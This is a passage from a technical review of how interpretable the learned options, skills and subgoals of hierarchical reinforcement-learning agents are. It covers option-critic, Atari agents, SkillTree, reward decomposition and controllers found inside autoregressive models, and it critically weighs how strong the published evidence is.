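Two methods produced the same pair of options, which is mildly reassuring. But the names "scan" and "navigate" follow almost directly from the task description, since Khetarpal and colleagues explain that the agent has to turn around, scan the room and then navigate to the box. It might be equally accurate to say that one option mostly turns and the other mostly moves forward. The two descriptions differ when the box is visible but off to one side, because a "scan" option would be complete at that point while a "turn" option would not. Neither team reports testing this case.

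In an earlier experiment, how agents used their options depended on the task. In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained a hopping robot with two options on a course with slippery blocks. They called the options' interpretability "obvious" because the robot used one option to hop along the clear stretches and both to pass a block. In the standard movement tasks, however, agents used one option only at the start of each episode, to build up momentum. The researchers judged this from how the agents used their options, and published videos, but gave no measure of interpretability.

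### Options in Atari games

Wayfarer is the most capable agent in this group. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested it on ten difficult Atari games, and it outscored the earlier agents that also learn without a model of the game and from a single copy of it. Wayfarer learns features of the game that change slowly as it plays, such as which region it is in, without being told what they mean. It then trains two options for each feature, one to increase its value and one to decrease it.

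Some learned options are easy to describe. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one option moved right and down ladders, and another moved left, using any ropes it met. Lintunen and Machado took these options from an agent that had seen only the first room and started them in other rooms. Both still behaved as described from several starting points. This is better evidence for the descriptions than a video from familiar surroundings, because the options could have behaved differently in new rooms. Still, the researchers selected the two options, and they call their evidence for the benefits of options "anecdotal".

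To see what the options did, the researchers prevented them from ending. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, one option then guided the agent through streets and secret passages for almost two minutes. In normal play, every option has a fixed chance of ending at each step, so an observer may see only part of such a route.

That option also changed a great deal during training. It moved at random at first, then covered more ground, and 6% of the way through training it led the detective to a gun needed for the case. "Fetch the gun" would have been a poor name for it earlier. In a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent relied on options soon after it found a new room, then shifted to primitive actions as the room became familiar, so the options explained its behavior least where it had the most experience.

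### Options that change after performance has settled

Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, found that ordinary option-critic options keep changing even after the agent has converged on a solution. They mapped the options in the four-rooms maze at three points, 100,000 frames of training apart, and the options' behaviour differed significantly from one map to the next.

The evidence is one set of maps, judged by eye. A single clear example is enough to show that options can be unstable, though it would be weak support for a claim that they are stable. A likely reason for the instability is that the reward doesn't depend on which option does what. Once two options can both get through a room, they can swap roles without reducing the reward.

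Chunduru and Precup proposed giving each option an attention mask, which multiplies each part of the option's observation by a number between 0 and 1. Training penalises masks that resemble one another and masks that change abruptly along the agent's path. In the maze, this gives each option something like its own region. The masks stayed fixed after convergence, and the options' behaviour was more stable.

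Unusually, the researchers also measured the result. Averaged over ten runs, a single option clearly dominated attention in 68% of the maze. But the probability that an option ran where its own attention was below 0.01 was 0.17, so the attention map is a good but imperfect guide to which option is running. These figures measure where an option operates, not what it does there. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalties partly to get diverse options, so tidy maps are less surprising.

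They also tried a division that a person might have chosen, assigning each of the four options to one room. The agent learned more slowly this way than with learned masks or with ordinary option-critic. This result, like Johnson and Weitzenfeld's test of hand-set doorway endings, suggests that a division people find natural may not suit the agent.

### Readable in one environment but not in another

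Young and Sutton (2023), in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*, used one method in several environments and got options of very different readability. Their agent plans by simulating possible futures. At each step it tries every combination of a first action and an option to follow afterwards, then takes the action that worked out best. Training adjusts the options so that, over any stretch of K steps, at least one of them would have made the choices that planning recommended. It does this by minimising

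−log Σₙ ρ(n | s₀) · Πₖ πₙ(aₖ | sₖ).

The product is the probability that option n takes all K recommended actions, and ρ is that option's weight in the starting state. The loss is small when a highly weighted option is likely to take all K actions, even if the other options are not.

In the Compass environment, the agent starts somewhere on a 15-by-15 grid. One edge carries a reward and the other three carry penalties. The agent can't see which edge has the reward, but it can find out through simulation. The four options it learned were almost exactly "go left", "go right", "go up" and "go down". For this environment, Young and Sutton printed each option's preferred move in every cell, which is much stronger evidence than a few episodes.

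The other environment is a small maze that the agent navigates by remote control. The agent moves around an 8-by-8 control panel with a button on each side, and every eight steps the last button it reached moves it one cell through the maze. The obvious names for options here would be "press up", "press left" and so on. The agent learned five options that improved its planning considerably. But when the researchers plotted the options for five random maze states, they found one that tended to move upward and judged the set "not very interpretable".

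They then measured how much an option reveals about the button the agent will reach. They sampled 1,000 starting states, ran each option 1,000 times from each state and recorded the first button reached. They calculated the entropy of the button and how much of it disappears once the option is known, a quantity called mutual information:

| What the observer already knows | Uncertainty about the button | Reduction from knowing the option | Share removed |
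|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the state | 1.31 | 0.19 | about 15% |
| The exact state | 0.87 | 0.36 | about 41% |

In Compass, by comparison, knowing that the option is "go left" would remove nearly all uncertainty about which edge the agent would reach. The maze options differed from one another, but what each one did depended heavily on the state. A short name would have to leave out that dependence, so it would predict little. The researchers took these measurements midway through training, so later options may have been clearer.

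Even the Compass names are of limited use as explanations, because the agent replans after every action and never commits to an option. "Go left" describes a future the agent considered at one step, and it may consider a different one at the next.

### New seeds, different options

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) raises the question of whether repeating the training produces the same options. The researchers released the paper in April 2026 but did the work between 2018 and 2021. Their agent gathers stone and wood in a 4-by-4 grid and crafts a hammer. The method discovers options from recordings of solved tasks rather than through reward, by searching for the set of options that makes the recorded actions most probable.

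The researchers found one set of four options and gave it to many new agents, each of which learned from scratch when to use them. They took 100 of these agents and counted how many were running each option at each time step. Nearly 60 began with option 4. Option 1 or option 2 usually came next, apparently for two equally short routes, and option 3 appeared later. All-purpose options would have given much more even counts. A count over 100 agents is better evidence than a chosen video, but some regularity was to be expected because the researchers had selected agents that gathered and crafted things in the same order.

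When Vereecken and colleagues repeated the search for options with new random seeds, they got "quite different option behaviors". The most common order of crafting and the pattern of option use both changed, though they did not quantify the difference. They attribute it to the problem being under-constrained, meaning that many sets of options fit the recorded trajectories equally well.

In a simplified example, a recording shows an agent fetching stone, making a hammer's head, fetching wood and making the handle. One set of options might divide this into "fetch" and "craft", and another into "produce the head" and "produce the handle". Both can reproduce every recorded step, so the recording gives no reason to prefer either. If a new seed only swapped the options' numbers, someone could match them up and keep the old names. But these two sets divide the behaviour in different places, so renumbering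 can't match them. Accurate names for one set of options therefore don't show that the task has to be divided that way.

### Why watching selected episodes is weak evidence

Much of the favourable evidence above comes from researchers who watched some episodes, thought of a name for an option and showed episodes that fit it. They therefore used the same material to choose the name and to support it.

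Selecting which episodes to show makes this worse. Suppose a name fits an option in only 30% of episodes. If three episodes are picked at random, the chance that all three fit is under 3%. But someone who watches 20 episodes has a 96% chance of finding at least three that fit, and those three would make a convincing figure. Researchers can do this without being dishonest, since it is natural to print clear examples.

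Research on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output, ran into a similar problem. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps and found that only three had additional experimental support. In Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not follow it.

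Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each interpretation into a prediction, then changing the game to test it. The same approach would work for options. If an option scans for a red box, it should keep turning in a room without one and terminate quickly when the agent starts facing the box.

A simple measurement can help show whether an option's name fits its behavior. The options in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) had separate rewards called Score and Health, so their names came from designers, but the researchers still checked what each option achieved. In two environments, the Score option gained more points but lost health, while the Health option regained health and gained fewer points. They also measured how much the options' actions overlapped over 100 episodes. Researchers could run the same checks on a learned option after someone has named it.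 An option named "retreat", for example, should increase the distance to the nearest enemy.

### A stronger test

A better test would separate the people who name the options from the people who use the names. None of the teams that named learned options ran one, but it could work like this:

1. Researchers train the agent with several seeds and keep every option from every run. They draw episodes at random and divide them into two sets.
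2. One group of people watches the first set with the number of the running option on screen. They write a short name for each option, or state that they can't find one.
3. A second group sees moments from the other set, together with the name of the running option. They predict something definite, such as which of four places the agent will reach next.
4. A third group makes the same predictions without names, and a fourth gets the names shuffled among the options.

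Suppose people choose correctly 60% of the time without names, 80% with the right names and 55% with shuffled ones. The right names add 20 percentage points to accuracy, and the drop with shuffled names shows that people rely on the names' meanings. If people also scored 60% with the right names, the names would add nothing, however apt they sounded. Options that nobody could name should still be counted, or the test would again favour the clearest examples.

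The researchers could then repeat the predictions in unfamiliar states and on a later version of the agent. For an agent trained with a new seed, they would first have to match the old options to the new ones, and failing to find good matches would also be a result.

The scanning and approaching options might do well in the naming stage but badly in the prediction stage, because anyone can guess without the names that the agent will turn when it faces a blank wall and walk forward when it faces the box. The names would be more useful where the next move is harder to guess from the picture, as at the junction of the T-shaped maze.

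## Subgoals and skill trees designed to be read

Some researchers have designed the hierarchy from the start so that people could read it, rather than training agents first and looking for names afterwards, as those in the previous section did. They always have to supply something by hand, such as a vocabulary, a set of possible subgoals or a list of separate rewards. How much we can conclude about learned options from the resulting explanations depends on how much the designer supplied.

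### Skills with two-word names

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) named every skill before the agent learned it. Their agent moves around two rooms in Minecraft and learns 24 tasks, each described by one of four verbs (find, get, put and stack) and one of six block colours. Training adds one verb at a time, so the policy for "Get blue" can call on the existing skill "Find blue", and "Stack blue" can call on both.

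At each step, the policy for the current task either issues an instruction to the level below or takes a primitive action such as "turn left". If it issues an instruction, it waits for the lower level to finish, as in call-and-return execution. Stacking two blue blocks might produce the record "Get blue, Find blue, Put blue", which a person can read directly. The upper level can use the older skills only through these instructions, so the words are part of how the agent works rather than captions added later.

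However, an instruction describes what the agent is attempting, which may differ from what it achieves. In the small rooms where it had trained, the agent completed 99.5% of "Find" tasks and 95.5% of "Stack" tasks. When the researchers removed the wall to make one big room, these figures fell to 72% and 61%. An agent without a hierarchy completed only 51.5% of "Find" tasks in the big room.

The evidence that people can interpret the agent is a set of example plans. In one, the agent issues the same "Find" instruction twice because the first attempt did not finish, which is useful for an observer to see. The agent learned how to carry out the subtasks and when to combine them, but Shu and colleagues supplied the subtasks themselves, along with the words, the order of learning and the reward for each task.

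### Subgoals as points in space

*Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) left more of the choice to the agent. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot arm has to push a cube across a table to a target. The upper level picks an intermediate position for the cube, and the lower level tries to push the cube there. The researchers display this position as a green dot. The last subgoal is always the target.

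Early in training, the subgoals are random points near the cube, since nearby points are easier to reach. The agent also learns from failed attempts by treating the cube's final position as the goal, a technique called hindsight experience replay. The upper level gradually takes over choosing the subgoals and learns which intermediate positions help. It can choose a point inside the table or in mid-air, but such subgoals earn little reward. After training, the chosen points lay on the tabletop, roughly halfway to the target.

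The researchers also mapped the value the upper level gave to every possible subgoal on the table. After one round of training, the values were nearly equal everywhere. By the end, a clear region of high values had formed between the cube and the target. The map lets an observer see which alternatives the agent rated almost as highly as the subgoal it chose, which the dot alone doesn't show. The agent learned at about the same speed as one without a hierarchy that used the same hindsight technique.

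This design falls between learned options and supplied subtasks. The agent learns which point to choose, but the designer has defined a subgoal as a position of the cube, which makes it readable. Beyret and colleagues acknowledge that the subgoals are harder to make out in another task, where a robot hand has to turn a block to a given orientation. In the episode they show, the hand missed its subgoal in the time allowed but still reached the final orientation. The subgoal guided the movement but was not an accurate prediction of where it would lead.

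As with the scanning and approaching options, the dot may add little in the easy case, since most people would guess that the cube will cross the middle of the table. An observer would learn more from the dot when the agent could reasonably go either way.

### Splitting a value into reasons

Rietz and colleagues combined subgoals with explanations of single actions from a method called reward decomposition. They were interested in cases where an agent could reasonably choose either of two options.

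Ordinary reinforcement learning combines everything the designer cares about into one reward. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. A mobile robot might get one reward for making progress and another, usually negative, for coming close to obstacles. The agent learns a separate value for each part c, written Q_c(s, a), and takes the action with the highest sum. After each step it updates every part as follows:

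Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α · [r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)].

Here r_c is the reward for that part, α is the learning rate, γ discounts later rewards, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in the new state s′. All parts have to use the same a⁺. If each part's update used the next action that was best for that part alone, the sum would no longer describe what the robot does.

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, the reward difference explanation subtracts one set of values from the other:

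Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

The result is a short list of advantages and disadvantages, for example "2 points better for progress, 1 point worse for obstacles".

Two experiments, neither involving subgoals, suggest that people benefit from seeing an agent's reward separated into parts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants who saw bars for the separate rewards understood the agent significantly better than those who did not. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the decomposition helped people judge what agents in Pacman and a driving game preferred.

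### One explanation for two routes

The values in a decomposition cover everything the agent expects to happen after the action, and this creates a problem when it has several good ways to continue. Suppose that a robot needs to reach either of two chargers. Charger A is to the west, past an obstacle, and charger B is to the north-east, with nothing in the way. The robot steps north, and we want to know why it didn't step south. With these invented values, the two chargers are equally good after either step, and an agent without subgoals heads for each of them half the time:

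| Where the robot is heading | Value of north (progress, obstacle) | Value of south (progress, obstacle) | Advantage of north (progress, obstacle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | −8, −2 | −10, −4 | +2, +2 |
| Charger A | −6, −4 | −6, −8 | 0, +4 |
| Charger B | −10, 0 | −14, 0 | +4, 0 |

The first row is the average of the other two, so it suggests that the robot stepped north partly to make progress and partly to avoid the obstacle. That is wrong for both routes. On the way to A, north and south are equally good for progress, so only the obstacle matters, while on the way to B the obstacle doesn't matter. The total doesn't show which route the robot is taking either, because north is better by 4 points in every row. Once the robot states its subgoal, we know which row applies and whether somebody standing near the obstacle should move.

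In this example, the first robot hadn't settled on a charger, so it had no hidden plan for the subgoal to reveal. A robot with subgoals has committed to one charger, and its explanation is clearer partly because its behavior is more definite.

### What the experiment showed

Rietz and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated square arena, 12 metres on each side. The agent moved 0.25 metres at a time and had to visit two places, one on the left and one on the right, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle that mattered mainly on the way to the left. The researchers trained one agent with reward decomposition alone and another that also had subgoals, until both agents succeeded every time.

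The researchers then placed the agent without subgoals halfway between the two places. Its values slightly favoured moving east, with little weight on the obstacle. An observer might conclude that it was going to the right-hand place first, but it could also have taken one step east and then turned back. When the researchers changed the agent's input to indicate that it had already visited the right-hand place, the obstacle carried more weight, although the agent had not moved. The explanation therefore depended on a destination it did not include.

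In the other agent, an upper level chose a subgoal from an 11-by-11 grid of points, and the lower level tried to reach it within ten steps. When the subgoal was behind the obstacle, the agent preferred to go south, and the decomposition showed that it did so to avoid the obstacle rather than to get closer to the subgoal. When the subgoal was not behind the obstacle, the agent preferred to go east because the subgoal was in that direction. The observer could check each explanation against the map, since an obstacle should matter when it stands between the agent and its subgoal.

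The analysis was qualitative and covered a few chosen states, and the researchers call a user study the most important future work. They designed both the subgoals and the separate rewards by hand. The subgoals are also short-range, since ten steps cover at most 2.5 metres. Because the upper level had an undivided reward, the method didn't explain why it picked one subgoal over another.

The paper openly describes a deeper problem with explanations based on values. A low obstacle value may mean that the agent has learned to avoid the obstacle, or that it has not yet learned that the obstacle is bad. The obstacle value of a step east was ten times larger with one subgoal than with the other, although the step led to the same position, because the agent would behave differently afterwards. The lower level's obstacle values also kept changing long after the agent was succeeding almost every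 time, so two people who inspected it at different points in training could have received quite different explanations of the same successful behaviour. Subgoals shorten the stretch of future behaviour that each value covers, but they don't solve this problem.

### Other ways to show what comes next

Rietz and colleagues argue that when several policies are equally good, an explanation of a single step needs subgoals or some similar context. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) provides context without a hierarchy, explaining an action by listing what the agent expects at each future step up to a chosen horizon. For the undecided robot above, the list could show an even chance of reaching either charger. This would be less helpful than a subgoal for predicting the route, but it would describe the robot accurately without changing how it works.

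*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Xing and colleagues, 2022) describes HEX-RL, a system that plays text adventure games. The name stands for Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning, but the system does not use options. It relies on a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "the egg is in the tree" that grows as the agent explores. The graph has four parts, which cover the player's location, the objects in the room, the objects the player carries and the attributes of objects. A mechanism called hierarchical graph attention weights the facts in each part, and the system turns the facts with the most weight into sentences such as "egg is interactable".

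HEX-RL's hierarchy organises facts, whereas an option hierarchy concerns how long decisions last. HEX-RL also explains longer stretches of play, but it does so afterwards, by filtering recorded games for the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Participants preferred its sentences to those of a simpler system, which is evidence for explaining an agent through a knowledge graph but not evidence about whether options help.

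### How SkillTree learns its skills

In all the hierarchies so far, a neural network chooses the subgoal or skill. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2025) replaces that network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a choice. Wen, Li and colleagues designed it for robot arms. A tree with 64 endpoints is too small to specify the motion of every joint at every moment, so it chooses among 16 skills instead.

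The first stage learns the skills from recordings of a robot doing various jobs, without labels for what it is doing:

1. The method cuts the recordings into segments of ten steps.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns the states and actions in each segment into a list of numbers.
3. The method replaces this list with the closest entry in a codebook, which has 16 entries in two of the test environments and 8 in the third. For example, if the encoder produces (0.8, 0.1) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the segment gets the first entry.
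4. A second network, the decoder, receives the codebook entry and the current state, and tries to reproduce the recorded action.

Training improves the encoder, codebook and decoder together, so the codebook entries come to represent common kinds of movement in the recordings. Each entry is a skill, and the decoder acts as its intra-option policy. A third model, called the skill prior, learns to predict, from the state at the start of a segment, which skill the recorded robot used.

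These are learned options, except that Wen and colleagues fixed the length of each skill at ten steps. They also needed the recordings, of which the Kitchen environment came with 601 and the Office environment with 2,331. They acknowledge that such data may not be available in practice.

### From a soft tree to a readable one

The second stage trains the tree by reinforcement learning. Every ten steps the tree picks a skill, and training rewards it for completing the task but penalises it for straying too far from the skill prior. Without guidance from the prior, the agent would have to find long sequences of useful skills by chance.

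Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a policy that can change gradually, so the researchers start with a soft decision tree. At each branching point, a soft tree goes left with probability

P(left) = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the observation, w and b are learned numbers, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in the option-critic example. In the Kitchen environment x contains 60 numbers, and a tree six levels deep has 63 branching points, so there are 63 × 61 = 3,843 learned numbers before we count those at the ends of the branches. The branching is also random. If each of six branching points sends the agent the more likely way 90% of the time, the agent follows the most likely path all the way down only about 53% of the time. A soft tree looks like a flowchart, but nobody could use it as one.

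The third stage copies the trained agent's choices of skill into an ordinary decision tree, a process known as distillation. The researchers run the agent 1,000 times and record which skill it chooses in each state. A standard algorithm called CART then builds a tree that reproduces these choices by comparing one number from the observation with a threshold at each branching point. In some versions, the researchers discard runs with few completed subtasks before building the tree.

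The new tree then takes over skill selection, so the tests a reader follows are the ones that determine the choice. This matters for faithfulness because researchers often build a simple tree to imitate a neural network that still makes the decisions, and such a tree can misrepresent the network.

### How well it performs

Wen and colleagues tested SkillTree on four simulated tasks. Two are set in a kitchen, where a robot arm must complete four subtasks in order, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on a burner and switching on the light. The third, from the CALVIN benchmark, also has four subtasks, including opening a drawer. In the fourth, the arm tidies an office by putting objects into containers.

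They compared it with SPiRL, a neural-network agent with a continuous range of skills, and with VQ-SPiRL, which has a fixed set of skills but still chooses among them with a neural network. They also used CART to copy SPiRL directly. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed:

| Agent | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office | Endpoints of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 | none |
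| VQ-SPiRL | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 | none |
| CART copy of SPiRL | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949 to 998 |
| SkillTree, soft | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, distilled | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, distilled from better runs | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

The version in the last row beats SPiRL on three of the four tasks, but it learned from selected runs and the neural-network agents did not. Without this selection, SkillTree does slightly or somewhat worse than SPiRL on three tasks and better on one. VQ-SPiRL is a closer comparison for the tree itself, since it also has a fixed set of skills, and the distilled tree does better than VQ-SPiRL on all four tasks. Choosing skills with a small tree therefore seems to reduce performance little or not at all.

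The difference in size is less impressive than it looks because the researchers limited the depth of the trees. A tree with six levels has at most 64 endpoints, and one with ten has at most 1,024. The figures show that 64 endpoints are enough once the agent has discrete skills and that nearly 1,000 are not enough to copy SPiRL, but they don't show that training produced a simple policy on its own.

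A much smaller tree is more persuasive. It has only three levels, and so at most eight endpoints, but it completed an average of 3.03 of the four subtasks in the first kitchen task. It would fit on one page, and a person could trace any decision through three tests.

### What the tree leaves unexplained

Those tests are hard to understand without a key to the coordinates and some idea of what the thresholds mean in the kitchen. One test checks whether object coordinate 2 is at most −1.29, and another checks whether joint position 5 is at most 2.06. The branch ends in a numbered skill, such as "skill 7". We can say exactly which measurements led the agent to choose skill 7, but not yet what that skill does.

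A neural network carries out the skill itself. In the 2024 preprint, Wen and colleagues conceded that this lower level "still lacks explainability". The published version does not list this among its limitations, although the lower level is still a neural network.

To find out what the skills do, they ran each skill alone for a whole episode and recorded how often it completed each of the seven kitchen subtasks. This is a better test than watching chosen episodes because it covers every skill. The skills favoured different subtasks to varying degrees. But a skill that opens the microwave when run alone from the start may do something else when the tree selects it halfway through, with the arm next to the kettle. Testing each skill from the states where the tree normally selects it would give more reliable names.

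The researchers also plotted the skills chosen during an episode in which the agent completed all four subtasks. It often picked the same skill several times in a row, which they take as a sign of stable, fairly long execution. However, choosing a skill repeatedly is not the same as committing to it, and the tree may choose as many as 28 times in an episode of up to 280 steps.

### Readable endings and readable reasons

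*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) learns when each skill ends instead of fixing its length. It uses 71 recordings from the same kitchen environment, each labelled only with which of three longer tasks it shows. The method, LOKI, looks for places where a model of the robot's movement suddenly becomes less accurate, which suggests that a new skill has begun. It then merges similar neighbouring segments and trains a termination function on the remaining boundaries. This function found the true ends of subtasks, to within four steps, with 93.7% accuracy.

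As with the doorway options, an observer can tell from such an ending where a skill will stop. However, Zhu and colleagues forced all recordings of the same task to share one sequence of skills, so some of the consistency they report comes from the method's design. The agent then follows that sequence as a fixed script. Its next step is easy to predict, but there is no longer a decision to explain, and the script has no branch for situations where another order would be better.

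The other paper, *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shares several authors with SkillTree and makes the tests themselves readable. Its tree tests named facts such as "bread inside microwave" instead of coordinates. A language model proposes the facts for each task, and a model that can interpret images labels the training pictures. A small network learns to score each fact between 0 and 1 from the robot's camera image, and the tree compares these scores with thresholds.

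The team used recordings from real robots to measure how far through a task the tree got before it first chose a wrong skill. When it also received the previous step's scores, the tree got through 95% of a task with fruit and snacks, 85% of a bread-heating task, 95% of a task with a glass of cola and 37% of a coffee-making task. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly got through 43%, 68%, 20% and 5%, respectively. In the bread task, adding the previous step's scores raised the tree's progress from 36% to 85%, because the right skill depends on what the robot has already done, which a single picture may not show.

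Readable names make the tree's mistakes easier to find. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree chose to open the door again because its score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578. Changing only that score to 1 made the tree correctly choose to close the door. Anyone who can see the bread could find this error, whereas an error in "object coordinate 2" would be much harder to spot. The name does hide some detail, because the tree compares a score with a threshold rather than acting on a plain yes or no.

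ConceptTree's skills also have readable names, such as "close (microwave)", but the researchers supplied them as a fixed list. SkillTree learned its skills, but the results are numbers that someone still has to interpret.

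## Temporally extended actions found inside a sequence model

SkillTree trains a set of skills and then a tree to choose among them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, started instead with an autoregressive model that had no separate skills. An autoregressive model predicts a sequence one step at a time from everything that came before, as large language models do with text. Kobayashi and colleagues hypothesized that a model trained only to predict an agent's next action already represents longer actions in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. This is plausible because it is easier to predict someone's next step if you know where they are going.

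If the hypothesis is right, researchers can look for options in an existing model. They can also test whether a name such as "go to blue" fits an option by changing the model's activations and watching where the agent goes.

### Recordings without subgoals

In both test environments, an agent has to visit coloured cells in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The first is a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours and four walls. The colours are grouped into four fixed pairs, and each pair is a subgoal. Each training task has three subgoals, and the test task has six. In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to cross a 4-by-4 grid by controlling its eight joints. Each of the four colours is a subgoal, with three per training task and four in the test task. In both environments, none of the transitions between subgoals in the test task occur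 in the training tasks.

The researchers therefore knew the true subgoals in advance. The base model did not receive them. It learned from recordings of expert agents, which contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoal labels. Training minimised

L(θ) = Σₜ [−ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ) − λ · ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ)],

where aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the observation and θ stands for the model's parameters. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the action the expert took. The second does the same for the next observation, with a weight of λ.

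### Reading a subgoal and steering towards it

The researchers first trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict the current subgoal from the activations at a single step. In the grid, accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the model, compared with 25% for guessing among four subgoals. No probe could always be right, because the first few steps towards red may also lead towards green. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved further along its path.

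A probe shows that activations contain information about the subgoal, but the model might not use it. To find out, the researchers froze the base model and changed its activations partway through:

eₜ ← eₜ + Uₜ · eₜ.

Here eₜ is the list of activations at one layer, and Uₜ is a matrix they call an internal controller. In this first experiment, they used the true labels to train one controller for each subgoal, then switched the controllers on in the order the test task required. The agents completed a large share of these new, longer tasks, although the paper gives the success rates only as a plot.

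This is much stronger evidence than the probes provide. A controller is a fixed matrix and is unlikely to contain the routes itself, so the frozen layers after it must be working out the individual moves. Controllers were best at changing subgoals near the middle of the model, while probes were best at reading them at a different depth and remained accurate almost to the end.

### Finding the controllers without labels

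The next step was to do without the labels. The researchers added a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the frozen model's activations and generates the controllers. At each step it works as follows:

1. An encoder proposes a new code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution whose mean μₜ and variance Σₜ it has calculated.
2. A switching unit produces a number βₜ between 0 and 1, and the metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code: zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁.
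3. A decoder turns zₜ into the matrix Uₜ, which steers the base model.

The old controller stays active when β is close to 0, and a new one replaces it when β is close to 1. In options terms, the code identifies the option, the steered base model is its intra-option policy, and β acts as the termination function. β must stay very close to 0 for a controller to persist. If it were 0.05 at every step, only 36% of the original code would remain after 20 steps.

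Training adjusts the metacontroller's parameters φ to minimise

L(φ) = Σₜ [−ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ) + α · D(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I))].

The first term again measures how well the steered model predicts the expert's actions. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's proposals depart from a standard normal distribution. That distribution contains no information about the recording, so the second term penalizes proposals that do. The constant α sets how strongly.

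The penalty on information matters because the encoder receives the whole recording during training, including the future. Without the penalty, it could pass on each upcoming action separately. Sending the destination once and then holding the code incurs a smaller penalty. The switching unit does not receive the future, so it can also control when to switch while an agent is acting. After training, β was nearly always close to 0 or 1, even though the loss, unlike that of option-critic with a deliberation cost, contained no penalty for switching.

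### Do the switches fall between subgoals?

Kobayashi and colleagues plotted β against the true subgoals for three example trajectories in each environment. The switches coincided with changes of subgoal, and they call the ant's segmentation "essentially perfect". They do not report how often switches were early, late or missing, though they could easily have counted these using the labels. To compare settings of α more widely, they judged by hand whether each switching pattern matched the subgoals.

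With a frozen base model, switches matched the subgoals over a range of values of α. When the researchers trained the base model and metacontroller together, most values of α led to a single switch at the beginning, after which one code ran for the whole episode, the familiar collapse in which one option never ends. The researchers conclude that the frozen model had already learned a representation organised around subgoals from prediction alone. Controllers for the grid also generalised better when the base model had trained for longer, which fits this conclusion.

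Kobayashi and colleagues call a frozen predictor "essential" for discovering temporally extended actions, which is too strong as a general claim. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) describes HiSD, a method that divides recordings from the games Craftax and Minecraft into skills using visual similarity and continuity over time. HiSD doesn't rely on a pretrained action predictor, and it outperformed CompILE, an older method that Kobayashi and colleagues used as a baseline.

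The controllers count as learned options, but the experts in the recordings pursued the designers' subgoals one after another, so the metacontroller recovered a division that was already in the data. This is easier than finding a useful division in data that nobody has structured around subgoals.

### Reinforcement learning over controllers

To learn the test tasks, the researchers replaced the encoder with a policy over options, π(zₜ | e₁…eₜ), which has access only to the past. It picks a code at the start and a new one whenever β passes a threshold. Everything except this policy stays fixed. They call the method internal reinforcement learning because the actions the policy learns to choose are changes to the model's activations.

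The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise, so it has to succeed by chance before it can learn. The pretrained model on its own succeeds about once in a million attempts. An agent that chose at random among four reliable controllers would complete the six subgoals of the grid task once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. With 1,024 episodes per batch, that is one success every four batches, compared with one in about a thousand batches for the pretrained model.

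Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- ordinary reinforcement learning on primitive actions, starting from the pretrained model
- CompILE, adapted to the same base architecture
- a metacontroller trained together with the base model
- a metacontroller forced to switch at every step

The success rates appear only as curves, each summarising 30 runs per method. For the ant, the researchers divided the rates by the expert's success rate of 70%, so a plotted value of 100% means the ant finished about 70% of its episodes.

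The last alternative is the most informative about persistence. It also had a high success rate at first, but it did not improve with training. In option-critic, agents whose options always ended after one step did about as well as the others, but here the agent learned only when its controllers lasted. One likely reason is that it is easier to tell which choices helped when a success follows six choices rather than dozens.

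### Moving a controller to a new situation

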